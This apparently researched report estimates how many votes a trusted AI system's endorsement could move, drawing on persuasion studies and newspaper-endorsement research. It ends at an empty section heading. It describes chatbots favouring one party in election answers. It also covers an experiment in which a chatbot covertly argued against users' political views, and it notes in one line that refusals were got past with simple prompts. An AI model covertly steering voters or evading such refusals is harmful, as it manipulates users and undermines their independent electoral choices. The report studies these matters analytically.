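# How many votes a trusted AI system's endorsement could move

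## What an AI endorsement is and how its effect is measured

An AI endorsement is a statement by an AI system that it prefers one candidate, one party or one side of a ballot measure, with or without reasons. Newspapers, trade unions and celebrities have made endorsements for generations, and political scientists and economists have tried to measure how many votes they moved. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok now answer questions from hundreds of millions of people, some of whom ask how to vote. This report is about how many votes would move if a system that many of these people trust made an endorsement.

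Nobody has directly measured how many votes an AI system's endorsement moves, because there is no known case of a widely used system endorsing one candidate to all its users. Two of the largest developers design their systems to avoid this. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT should be objective by default and should not conceal relevant facts to nudge a user in some direction. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, and adding instructions on neutrality to every conversation on the company's website.

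Some chatbot answers have come close to being endorsements. On election day in November 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, published an answer in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, recommended Democrats for governor, lieutenant governor and attorney general of Virginia, and no Republicans. A year later the research studio Convovo asked two models about nearly 500 races through their developer interfaces, demanding a single name each time. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The consumer apps refused the same question, as the Ukrainian journalist Сизов reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), though the study's leader later got past the refusals with simple prompts.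 Differences in model versions, races and prompts may partly explain why Grok favoured Democrats in the first case and Republicans in the second. These were all answers to individual questioners, and nobody measured their effect on votes. An estimate therefore has to come from cases that resemble an AI endorsement in some respects and differ in others.

### Public verdicts, personal recommendations and covert steering

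Suppose that Ruiz and Hale are running for mayor. An AI assistant could favour Ruiz in three ways.

With a public verdict, the assistant tells everyone who asks, whether tenant or landlord, that it would vote for Ruiz. The local newspaper reports this, so people who have never opened the app hear about it too.

In a personal recommendation, the assistant names the candidate who better suits what the user wants. It would recommend Ruiz to a tenant who has said she cares most about rents, and Hale to a landlord who wants lower property taxes.

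With covert steering, the assistant favors Ruiz without stating a preference. It describes Ruiz's record at length and Hale's in one sentence, and it mentions a lawsuit against Hale whenever the race comes up.

This report estimates the effect of the public verdict. There is more evidence about the other two, and it is easy to misread as evidence about the public verdict. If an assistant's personal recommendations lead 3,000 people to switch to Ruiz and 2,800 to switch to Hale, they change 5,800 votes, but Ruiz gains only 200. A trial can therefore find a large effect on individuals even when the effect on the result is close to zero. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment of this type with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Voters who used an AI voter guide chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences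 than voters who used their usual sources did. That is a good result for a voter guide, but a closer match can come from switches in either direction.

A chatbot's advice can fall into more than one category. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported a test by the Dutch data protection authority in which chatbots acting as voting aids put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. Such advice is personal in form, but in effect it is covert steering, intended or not, because it pushes many users the same way and a user who sees only one answer cannot see the pattern.

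Covert steering also raises a problem of exposure, which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Attitudes in this group moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread). Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. Treated as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert effect was about 1 percentage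 point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open effect was about 21 points.

Part of the gap arises because 40% of the steered group never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app. But that explains only a little of it. If the whole effect fell on the other 60%, it would average roughly 0.057 standard deviations among them, still about a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark seems to persuade people much less than a sustained argument. A public endorsement doesn't depend on the subject coming up in a conversation and can reach people through the news, so the small covert figure is a poor guide to its effect. The large figure is also a poor guide, for a different reason.

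### The preference and the reasons for it

An endorsement, such as "I would vote for Ruiz," states which candidate the source prefers. It differs from an argument, such as "Ruiz balanced the budget and Hale did not," which can persuade someone who doesn't know who made it. Newspapers usually print the two together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. An experiment that cleanly separates them would need four groups: one that hears nothing, one that learns only which candidate the source prefers, one that reads the reasons without learning the source's preference, and one that gets both. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the endorsement.

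Most trials of AI persuasion test how well a model argues for a position. In the first study of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, participants conversed by text with one of four chatbots, which argued against a $15 minimum wage or for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some of the chatbots had only a general instruction to persuade, and others had instructions to persuade with information. Such trials don't test whether people would defer to a model that simply announced its choice. That depends on source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy the audience believes the source to be.

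An endorsement also spreads more easily than an argument, because it fits in a headline, while an argument takes minutes of attention that a person has to be willing to give. If a leading chatbot endorsed a presidential candidate, a large part of the public would probably learn of it within days, and most of them would never read its reasons. The relevant measure for those people is the effect of the endorsement alone, which figures from long persuasive conversations are likely to overstate. The conversation trials are a closer match for users who ask the assistant to explain itself, since they get both the endorsement and the argument.

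### Reach, persuasion rate, vote share and margin

Four quantities connect an endorsement to an election result. Reach is the share of voters who receive the endorsement. The persuasion rate is the share of people who come to support the endorsed side because of the endorsement, among those who received it and did not already support that side. Vote share is one side's percentage of the votes, and margin is its lead over the other side. In a two-way race, a voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by twice as much as the vote share.

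The usual formula for the persuasion rate comes from DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, a 2007 study of the conservative American channel's arrival on cable television. It compares two groups of voters, one more exposed to a message than the other:

**persuasion rate = (difference in vote share ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already persuaded**

The first division corrects for people in the more exposed group who never received the message and people in the other group who did. The second removes people the message could not have persuaded because they already agreed with it. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) describes this as ruling out "preaching to the converted".

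The formula can also be used in reverse to predict an election result. Suppose a million people vote in a city that is evenly split between Ruiz and Hale, and an endorsement of Ruiz reaches 20% of them, or 200,000 people. Half of those already support Ruiz, which leaves 100,000 who might be persuaded. At a persuasion rate of 5%, 5,000 of them switch, giving Ruiz 505,000 votes and Hale 495,000. Ruiz's vote share rises by 0.5 percentage points, which produces a lead of 1 point.

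If those 5,000 people would otherwise have stayed at home, Ruiz would gain 5,000 votes and Hale would lose none, so Ruiz's share would rise by only about a quarter of a point and the margin by half a point. DellaVigna and Kaplan account for this by correcting for turnout. At the low end of their range they find a persuasion rate of 3.4%, whereas the simple formula, applied to the same figures as though every adult voted, would give about 6%. When a message can win non-voters as well as opponents, a lower rate is enough to produce the same shift in vote share. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, they estimate a separate rate for mobilising non-voters.

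### From the audience to the electorate

A message has a larger effect on the people who hear it than on the electorate as a whole when some voters do not hear it and some already agree. DellaVigna and Kaplan report the effect of Fox News on the 2000 presidential election at three scales. The channel persuaded between 3% and 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. In the towns whose cable systems carried it, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Only about 35% of households could get the channel, so the national shift was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. Treating the percentage of viewers persuaded as the national shift would exaggerate the effect at least fifteenfold.

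A persuasion rate depends on who counts as having been reached. The range of 3% to 8% counts anyone who remembered watching Fox News in the past week. When DellaVigna and Kaplan counted only people whose diaries showed they had watched for at least half an hour, the rate rose to between 11% and 28%, because the same number of converts was divided by a much smaller audience. *Blameocracy* (2025), which applies the formula to political rhetoric and donations, gives a rate of 0.94% if the message reached everyone it could have reached and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. A persuasion rate is therefore usable only with the definition of reach that produced it. Multiplying the 28% for half-hour viewers by the number of people who remembered watching in the past week would overstate the votes by a factor of more than three.

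Researchers who use the persuasion rate with that care can compare studies that otherwise have little in common, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) adopted it for that purpose in their survey of research on persuasion. Among the earlier studies that DellaVigna and Kaplan converted to the same scale, a single thirty-second political advertisement shown in a laboratory had a rate of about 8%, measured by voting intentions. A free subscription to the *Washington Post* had a rate of about 11%, measured by how people said they had voted. The second figure is somewhat doubtful, because other households in the same experiment received the right-wing *Washington Times* and also moved towards the Democrats, although not by a statistically significant amount.

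Jun and Lee show that the formula gives a true persuasion rate only if the message drives nobody away, which may not hold for an endorsement. Suppose that in the mayoral race the endorsement won over 5,000 of Hale's supporters and put off 2,000 of Ruiz's. The formula would count only the net gain of 3,000 and return a rate of 3%. The net figure is the right one for predicting a result, but a newspaper's rate would be a poor guide to an AI company's if the company puts off more people. The formula can also err in the other direction. In the abstract of the published version of *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee conclude that the measure in common use often overstates the causal rate.

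### Audiences that choose their source

Measuring a message's effect on votes requires comparing groups that would have voted alike without it. Such groups are hard to find because people choose what they read and watch and whom they admire. In 2000, 37.5% of the Fox News audience called themselves Republicans, against 26.2% of everyone else. Some of that 11-point difference may be due to persuasion, since the survey was taken after the channel arrived, but some of it is surely due to Republicans choosing a channel they liked. Similarly, if most readers of a liberal newspaper or fans of an outspoken singer vote for the endorsed candidate, they might have done so without the endorsement.

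DellaVigna and Kaplan avoided this problem by comparing towns instead of viewers. Cable companies had added Fox News at different times, largely because of their own contracts and channel capacity. After controlling for geography and the features of the local cable system, they found that, among 9,256 towns, those that had the channel by 2000 had not been drifting towards the Republicans before it existed. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used the channel's position in the cable line-up, which was also accidental, and confirmed the approximate size of the effect.

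Random assignment deals with self-selection more directly but only partly solves it. Jun and Lee point out that even if a researcher gives away newspaper subscriptions by lottery, people's politics may still affect whether they read the paper. DellaVigna and Kaplan note that self-selection probably makes their own estimate of the persuasion rate too low rather than too high, because their calculation overstates how many viewers were non-Republicans.

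With chatbots, the bias could raise or lower the estimate. People who choose an assistant because they like its answers may already agree with its verdict, which would leave few votes to win. But people who ask it how to vote may be undecided and unusually ready to take advice, so a persuasion rate measured among them would be too high for the much larger number who only read about the verdict in the news.

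## Why voters give more weight to some sources than others

An endorsement is useful to a voter who knows less about a race than the endorser does, because she can copy the endorser's choice instead of studying the race herself. But the endorser may be wrong or want different things than she does, so she has to judge the source before she can use the advice. Political scientists have worked out in some detail how a sensible voter would do this, and psychologists have run experiments on how people actually respond to different sources.

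### Shortcuts for voters who know little

In November 1988 Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance, none of which carried a party label. The insurance industry sponsored two, trial lawyers backed a third, a dissident insurer backed a fourth, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed the fifth, Proposition 103. The industry's $60 million campaign was the most expensive the state had seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*.

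Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed people who had just voted on these measures. Among those who knew little about the details, the ones who knew which side the insurance industry had taken voted much as well-informed people did, while the others voted differently. Voters could use this shortcut without liking the insurers. A driver who wanted lower premiums and knew that the insurers opposed a measure had a reason to vote for it. An industry's arguments can still win votes when its open endorsement would lose them. The Los Angeles Times reported that the insurers' advertising had convinced many voters outside the Los Angeles area that Proposition 103 might raise their premiums.

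Twenty years later Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, ran a similar exit poll and added a check that Lupia had not made. They interviewed 1,002 people at 13 polling places in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have forced California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. The electricity companies had spent almost $30 million campaigning against it. As in 1988, people who knew the companies' position voted like people who knew facts about the measure. The added check was a question about whether respondents favoured more renewable energy even at higher prices. After accounting for that answer, people who knew the companies' position, people who knew the facts and people who knew neither all voted alike. About 26% of the sample voted against their own stated preference, and people who knew the endorsement were no less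 likely to do so.

Some voters who appeared to err may have had good reason to think the measure was badly designed. Still, the San Diego result weakens the inference from 1988, because two groups can vote alike for reasons other than the endorsement. Neither study randomly assigned voters to learn of an endorsement, so self-selection may explain part of the 1988 pattern. The two polls make it plausible that voters use endorsements as shortcuts, but they don't measure how many votes an endorsement moves.

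### How far an endorsement should move a voter

A small calculation shows what a voter ought to do with an endorsement if she treats it as evidence. Take the mayoral race between Ruiz and Hale, and a voter who thinks there is a 0.4 probability that Ruiz is the better candidate. She will vote for whichever of the two she thinks more likely to be better, so at present she is voting for Hale. Then a source endorses Ruiz. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply in the form of odds:

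**new odds = old odds × (chance of this endorsement if Ruiz is better ÷ chance of it if Hale is better)**

A voter who thinks Ruiz has a 0.4 probability of being the better candidate, and Hale 0.6, has odds of two to three on Ruiz. A neutral source that picks the better candidate 75% of the time endorses Ruiz with probability 0.75 when Ruiz is better and 0.25 when Hale is. An endorsement of Ruiz therefore triples her odds to two to one, which raises her belief in Ruiz from 0.4 to 0.67 and switches her vote from Hale to Ruiz.

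Now suppose the source leans towards Ruiz, endorsing Ruiz 90% of the time when Ruiz is better and 75% of the time when Hale is. The ratio of these rates is only 1.2, so the same endorsement raises her belief that Ruiz is better to 0.44, which is not enough to change her vote.

| Belief in Ruiz beforehand | After a neutral source endorses Ruiz | After a source leaning to Ruiz endorses Ruiz | After a source leaning to Ruiz endorses Hale |
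|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A committed Hale supporter who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.25 when the neutral source endorses Ruiz. Her belief has more than doubled, but she still votes for Hale. The neutral source wins over only Hale supporters who start above 0.25, and the leaning source only those who start above about 0.45. The persuasion rate therefore depends on the electorate as well as the source. If 12% of the Hale supporters who hear the neutral source's endorsement start between 0.25 and 0.5, the persuasion rate is 12%. Very few may start in that range in a presidential race, where most voters made up their minds long ago, but many more probably do in a low-information race, so the same endorsement would move more of them.

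The last column of the table shows what happens when the leaning source surprises people by endorsing Hale. It does this 10% of the time if Ruiz is better and 25% of the time if Hale is, a ratio of 2.5 in Hale's favour. That is enough to change the mind of a voter who had put the probability that Ruiz is better at 0.6, or even at 0.7. The voter at 0.6 expects such an endorsement only 16% of the time, so the source is usually of little use to her but occasionally very useful.

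The political scientist Randall Calvert built a theory of advice on this point in 1985. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied it to foreign policy: when an adviser who nearly always favours a course of action opposes it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given. Calvert showed that under reasonable conditions a rational decision maker should seek out sources that share her leanings, even if they take no less effort to consult and she takes no pleasure in them. For example, a voter might believe with probability 0.8 that Ruiz is the better candidate. If the neutral source endorses Hale, her belief falls only to 0.57, so she votes for Ruiz whichever candidate that source endorses and has no reason to consult it. But she might also read a newspaper so loyal to Ruiz's party that it would endorse Hale only 5% of the time if Ruiz were better,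 and 30% of the time if Hale were. If that paper endorses Hale, her belief in Ruiz falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and she votes for Hale.

An AI system's endorsement would therefore carry different weight with different people, depending on what each expected. Users who think a chatbot leans left would learn little if it endorsed a Democrat but a good deal if it endorsed a Republican. Users who think it is neutral would give either endorsement equal weight. Newspaper endorsements provide a real-world test of this prediction, because readers know which party a paper usually supports.

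### Knowledge and shared interests

The calculation so far takes the voter's opinion of the source as given. In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked where that opinion should come from, and Lupia (2004) sets out their model step by step. A listener has to choose between two options, and a speaker, who is free to lie, tells her that one of them is better. She doesn't know which option is better for her, whether the speaker shares her interests (she gives this a probability *c*), or whether he knows the answer (probability *k*). A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests are opposed to hers. A speaker who doesn't know says whatever he expects to bring about the result he prefers.

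Lupia and McCubbins proved that the listener can sensibly believe the speaker only if *c* is above 0.5 and *k* is above zero. The reason is visible in the ratio from the previous calculation, which in their model becomes:

**ratio = (ck + f) ÷ ((1 − c)k + f)**

Here *f* is the chance that the speaker knows nothing and endorses Ruiz anyway. If the speaker is certain to know the answer, *k* is 1, *f* is zero, and the ratio is *c* ÷ (1 − *c*). When *c* is 0.75, the ratio is 3, the same as for the neutral source that was right 75% of the time. It falls to 1 when *c* is 0.5, and the listener then learns nothing from the endorsement, however much the speaker knows.

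Expertise and trustworthiness, the two parts of source credibility, correspond roughly to *k* and *c*. In the model, any knowledge above zero can be of some use, but only if the voter thinks the source is more likely than not to share her interests. For the voter who puts Ruiz at 0.4, an all-knowing source that she thinks is 55% likely to share her interests raises her belief to 0.45. A neighbour who knows the answer only half the time, and otherwise picks Ruiz or Hale by coin toss, raises it to 0.64 if she is 95% sure that he shares her interests. The more firmly she supports Hale, the more she must trust a source before its endorsement of Ruiz can change her vote. Even if the source knows everything, she must be more than 60% sure that it shares her interests when she starts at 0.4, and more than 90% sure when she starts at 0.1.

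This suggests that whether expertise or trustworthiness matters more depends on whether people disagree about facts or values. When they disagree about facts, they mostly want the right answer from a source. Unless the source has a motive to deceive, *c* is high and differences in expertise decide whom they believe. When they disagree about values, they mean different things by "better". The tenant and the landlord may both accept that an AI system understands the housing market and still have no reason to think that it weighs rents against property taxes as they do. On such questions trustworthiness matters more, in the sense of wanting what the voter wants. This conclusion comes from the theory, and the classic experiments cannot confirm it because their credible sources were usually both more expert and more trustworthy.

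Very one-sided sources lose their value even when they are well informed. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser who knows less, a biased expert who knows more, or both. If the expert's bias increases moderately, the leader may drop the aligned adviser, because the expert is more likely to be truthful when advising alone. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the expert.

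A person who relies on an AI assistant for help with tax forms or computer code learns mainly how competent it is. On those subjects, she and the assistant's maker both want the answer to be correct. She learns much less about whether the assistant or its maker would favor the same candidate for mayor as she does. High general trust in a chatbot therefore probably overstates how much weight its political endorsement would carry.

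Outside pressure can partly substitute for shared interests. In the model, a listener can also believe a speaker who would be penalized for lying, whose statement she might be able to verify, or who has to go to some expense to speak. Lupia describes laboratory games in which one person earned a dollar for each coin toss she predicted correctly after hearing "heads" or "tails" from an adviser. The adviser earned money when she succeeded in some rounds and when she failed in others, and some rounds added a fine for lying or a chance that she would see the true result. According to Burnett and colleagues, these experiments supported the theory. Verification can make an endorser's reasons more credible, but it helps less with the verdict, because a voter can look up whether Ruiz balanced the budget but can't confirm in the same way that Ruiz is preferable.

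### Experiments that change only the source

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes the best-known experiment on source credibility. Students in a Yale history class received a booklet of four short articles, and the researchers varied the source named at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. The other articles covered the sale of antihistamines without a prescription, the blame for a steel shortage, and the effect of television on cinemas. Each article had two versions with opposing conclusions, so that neither the topic nor the conclusion was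 tied to the source.

The main analysis covered 244 article readings by the 61 students who attended all three sessions. When the source was credible, 23.0% of readings led to a change of opinion in the article's direction, after subtracting changes the other way, compared with 6.6% when it was not. The articles' wording was identical for both kinds of source, and students learned the facts about equally well from each, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly.

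The gap varied widely between topics. On submarines, the figure was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, at 16.7% to 12.9%, although far fewer students called her trustworthy. This may be chance, since each group had only about 30 readings, or students may have thought a film columnist knew about films.

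The average gap of 16 points is large, but it is the gap between a trusted source and a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, and they suspected that most of the gap came from readers rejecting the distrusted sources and that the trusted ones added little. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how much influence an endorser can lose through distrust than of how much it can gain through trust. Everyone also read a full article, not just an endorsement.

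*On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) tested whether the effect of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that stresses one consideration over another, depends on the credibility of its source. In one experiment, students read a web page about a request by the Ku Klux Klan to hold a rally on a university campus. The page presented the request as a matter of either free speech or public safety, and it bore the logo of either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. Among students who saw the *Times* logo, those who read the safety version were significantly less willing to allow the rally than those who read the free-speech version. Among students who saw the *Enquirer* logo, the frame made almost no difference. The other experiment, on federal aid to the poor, gave a similar result, with the retired general Colin Powell as the credible source and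 the talk-show host Jerry Springer as the less credible one.

These results support, with some reservations, the view that people discount a source they don't believe. The four rally groups had 17 or 18 students each, too few to rule out a modest effect for the *Enquirer*. The articles also did not say whether the university should allow the rally, so they were not endorsements. In the Powell experiment, Powell's two messages led readers to different opinions, but none of the groups differed significantly in overall opinion from students who had read no framed statement. The comparison with those students matters more for counting votes, because it estimates how far a message moved people from the opinion they would otherwise have held.

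The choice of sources also makes it hard to separate the effects of expertise and trustworthiness. Before the experiments, Druckman asked other students to rate possible sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The *Times* scored 3.4 for knowledge and 3.7 for trust, against 2.3 and 1.5 for the *Enquirer*. Powell led Springer by 1.4 points on both. Separating the two effects would require a source that people consider knowledgeable but don't trust, and another that they trust but consider uninformed.

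The source's influence also depends on how much thought people give the issue. According to two widely used theories of persuasion, the heuristic-systematic model and the elaboration-likelihood model, people rely more on simple cues, such as who is speaking, and less on the arguments when they lack the time or interest to think the issue through. An endorsement should therefore have the most influence in contests where voters have the least interest, provided that they hear about it.

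### How long the advantage of a trusted source lasts

Hovland and Weiss gave the students a third questionnaire four weeks after they had read the articles. By then the net change of opinion had fallen from 23.0% to about 12% for credible sources and risen from 6.6% to 14% for the others, so the credible sources no longer had an advantage. Hovland and Weiss thought that distrust had at first stopped readers from accepting arguments they had learned, and that after a month readers no longer connected those arguments with their sources.

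The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted source. The name comes from a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, in which an army propaganda film had changed opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and some reviewers concluded that it wasn't real. Kumkale and Albarracín's (2004) meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, distinguished an absolute effect, in which the distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time, from a relative one, in which it loses less influence than a trusted message does. The significance test in the Yale study was for the 18-point difference between the opinion changes for trusted and distrusted sources, so it establishes the relative effect more firmly than the absolute one.

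Kumkale and Albarracín found that delayed persuasion was greater when the arguments and the reason for doubt both made a strong first impression. It was also greater when the audience was able and motivated to think about the message, and when people learned about the doubtful source only after taking in the message. On one account, the order matters because what people learn first stays with them longer. In 17 experiments by Pratkanis and others, delayed persuasion appeared mostly when people learned about the source last.

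That detail affects how the Yale figures apply to AI. Hovland and Weiss printed the source's name at the end of each article, where its influence should fade fastest. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice knows from the start what she is talking to, and a news story about an AI endorsement would have the system's name in the headline. The source's influence might therefore last longer than it did at Yale. A sleeper effect seems unlikely for a bare endorsement, because it gives voters no arguments to remember after they forget who endorsed Ruiz.

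Reminders of the source should matter too. Hovland and Weiss expected a source to regain its influence if someone mentioned it again when asking for an opinion, and they expected no sleeper effect on issues that always bring the source to mind. The effect shrank by nearly half in four weeks, so an endorsement that voters hear only once, in early October, could lose much of its influence by election day. An endorsement should fade less if the news keeps repeating it or if users can ask for it again on the morning of the election.

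### Whether political trust is more than agreement

All of this assumes that people trust a source for reasons that exist before it endorses anyone. One objection is that political trust is mostly agreement, so people call a source fair while it takes their side and stop trusting it when it takes the other. If so, a widely trusted AI system would lose the trust of half its audience on the day it endorsed a candidate.

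The Yale data give the objection some support. Hovland and Weiss asked students whether each author's conclusion was justified by the facts. When the source was credible, 72% of those who had already agreed with the conclusion said it was, compared with 50% of the rest. When the source was not credible, the figures were 51% and 37%. Prior agreement made about as much difference as the source's reputation.

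Lupia describes a telephone survey experiment in which interviewers asked 1,464 people whether it was a good idea to spend money on more prisons. A randomly chosen fifth heard no speaker's view. The others were first told that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk-show host, or Phil Donahue, a liberal one, supported or opposed the spending. Respondents also said how much they thought the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him on political issues, which was the measure of trust. Lupia concludes that perceived knowledge and trust are the fundamental influences, and that a shared ideology matters because people infer the other two from it.

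Druckman points out that people who rate a source after hearing its message may call it credible because they liked the message, and that people who rate it beforehand may follow it to seem consistent. Either way, trust and persuasion will be correlated even if trust has no effect. He therefore took his ratings from separate students and assigned the sources at random. The same problem affects any survey in which people who say they trust AI also say they would follow its advice.

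The Bayesian model makes the objection more precise and partly supports it. Suppose a voter is 75% sure that a fully informed source shares her interests, and the source endorses Ruiz. If she had thought there was only a 10% chance that Ruiz was the better candidate for her, either she was wrong about Ruiz and the source shares her interests (0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075), or she was right and it doesn't (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225). The second is three times as likely, so her trust in the source falls from 75% to 25%. If she had given Ruiz a 40% chance, her trust would fall only to 67%, and if she had given Ruiz a 90% chance, it would rise to 96%. On these assumptions, it is rational for a voter to trust a source less because it disagrees with her.

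The model's predicted vote count already accounts for this loss of trust. The voter who starts at 0.4 still switches to Ruiz, and those who lose most of their trust are firm Hale supporters who would not have switched anyway. Their loss of trust would matter later, when the source next advises them.

Distrust might also reverse an endorsement's effect. In Druckman's experiment on aid to the poor, people who read Springer's warning about government spending had a more favourable view of extra aid's effect on the budget than people who read his humanitarian appeal. Researchers have also seen voters who liked a candidate come to like him more after hearing something bad about him. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, describe conditions under which a rational voter would react this way, though some take the reaction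 as a sign of irrational loyalty.

Trust in a source depends on more than agreement with it. People can learn from a source that goes against its own side, and a fine for lying can make an opponent's advice worth following. Hovland and Weiss also found that students thought less of an article when they disagreed with it, but that reading the articles did not significantly change how trustworthy they thought the sources were. This was so even though many of them had just read a respected source arguing against their own opinion. However, the articles were about submarines, steel, antihistamines and cinemas, and a student could be wrong about any of these without having to reconsider how to vote.

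## What newspaper endorsements have done to votes

Researchers can test these ideas on real voters by studying newspaper endorsements. Each endorsement is public and has a known publication date, so researchers can compare how the paper's readers planned to vote before and after it appeared.

### Expected and surprising endorsements

Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, made this comparison for the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In the months before each election, the National Annenberg Election Survey had asked hundreds of people a day whom they would vote for and which newspaper they read most often. Knight and Chiang added the date and direction of each paper's endorsement. Their sample contained 32,014 people, 12% of whom were interviewed after their paper had endorsed a candidate. To avoid mistaking a paper's lasting appeal to one party's voters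 for persuasion, they compared readers with readers of the same paper interviewed earlier. They also allowed for daily changes in national opinion.

They first estimated how predictable each endorsement was. They calculated the probability that a newspaper would endorse the Democrat from its owner, the election year and the share of its readers who already supported the Democrat. In 2000 this probability was 90% for the *New York Times* and 17% for the *Dallas Morning News*.

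They then used the probability to measure credibility. In their model, a newspaper learns something about how much better one candidate is than the other, which gives it a score on a bell curve centred on zero. It endorses the Democrat if the score is above a threshold that depends on the newspaper's politics. The endorsement's credibility is the average of all the scores above that threshold. The *New York Times* would endorse Al Gore at 90% of possible scores, and those scores average only about 0.2. The *Denver Post* would endorse him at 35% of possible scores, which average about 1.06.

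Finally, they estimated that each unit of credibility moved readers' voting intentions by 2.9 percentage points towards the endorsed candidate. Multiplying a paper's credibility by 2.9 gives the estimated effect of its endorsement in percentage points.

| Newspaper in 2000 | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Shift among readers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 90% | Gore | 0.5 |
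| *Dallas Morning News* | 17% | Bush | 0.9 |
| *Washington Post* | 54% | Gore | 2.1 |
| *Chicago Sun-Times* | 58% | Bush | 2.7 |
| *Denver Post* | 35% | Gore | 3.1 |

Brown University (2011), announcing the journal version of the study, also put the share of readers swayed by the two most predictable endorsements at less than 1%.

The figures for individual papers are uncertain. The 3.1 points for the *Denver Post* come from a single estimate for all papers combined, not a separate measurement in Denver, and the error range is about 0.4 to 5.8 points. When Knight and Chiang analysed the two elections separately, the effect of credibility was statistically significant only in 2004, but the published figures for individual papers are for 2000. Allowing each paper's readers to have their own trend over the campaign reduced the estimate from 2.9 to 2.3 points and made it less statistically significant.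 But the result was similar when they judged predictability from a paper's past endorsements, and the estimate was higher, at 5.1 points, among readers who called themselves moderates.

Without adjustment for credibility, the average endorsement moved readers by 1.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Knight and Chiang conclude that readers discount bias so thoroughly that a paper cannot help a party by always endorsing it. By their formula, the *New York Times* would have moved about 5% of its readers by endorsing Bush, ten times as many as it moved by endorsing Gore, but there was only a one in ten chance that the paper would endorse Bush.

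The same formula gives a first estimate for an AI system. If people thought it equally likely to endorse either candidate, its endorsement would move about 2.3% of its regular audience. That is a smaller share than the *Denver Post* moved but more than four times the share the *New York Times* moved.

### When a surprise fails to persuade

A surprising endorsement may also look like a mistake. In *Surprise me if you can*, Casas, Fawaz and Trindade (2016) separated endorsements that broke with a newspaper's past choices from endorsements that clashed with its language. They classified the language with an index that compares a newspaper's wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. In 2008 the *Chicago Tribune* endorsed a Democrat for president for the first time in its history (The Conversation, *Why newspaper endorsements might matter more in this election*), but its language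 already resembled that of Democrats in Congress, so the endorsement was surprising only in light of its past choices.

The researchers studied endorsements by the 100 largest newspapers in the 100 days before the 2008 and 2012 elections. They measured the effect with prices from Intrade, a betting market where a contract paid $10 if Barack Obama won. Endorsements that broke with a paper's past choices moved the price, but those that clashed with the political leaning of its language had no effect. Republican endorsements had the largest effect when they came from papers with Republican-leaning language. Knight and Chiang's theory predicts the opposite, though they measured a paper's leaning by its readers and owner rather than its language.

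These results cannot be converted into a number of votes, because in a close race a small change in expected votes produces a large change in the probability of winning, and because the price reflects what traders thought an endorsement would do. Casas and colleagues argue that well-informed traders would correct any mistaken belief about endorsements, but those traders could not see an endorsement's true effect before the election either. The study is more useful as a warning that a surprising endorsement will not necessarily influence voters. If an AI assistant endorsed a candidate whose policies it had criticised in its other answers, users might suspect a fault or interference by its owner.

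### Local papers and better candidates

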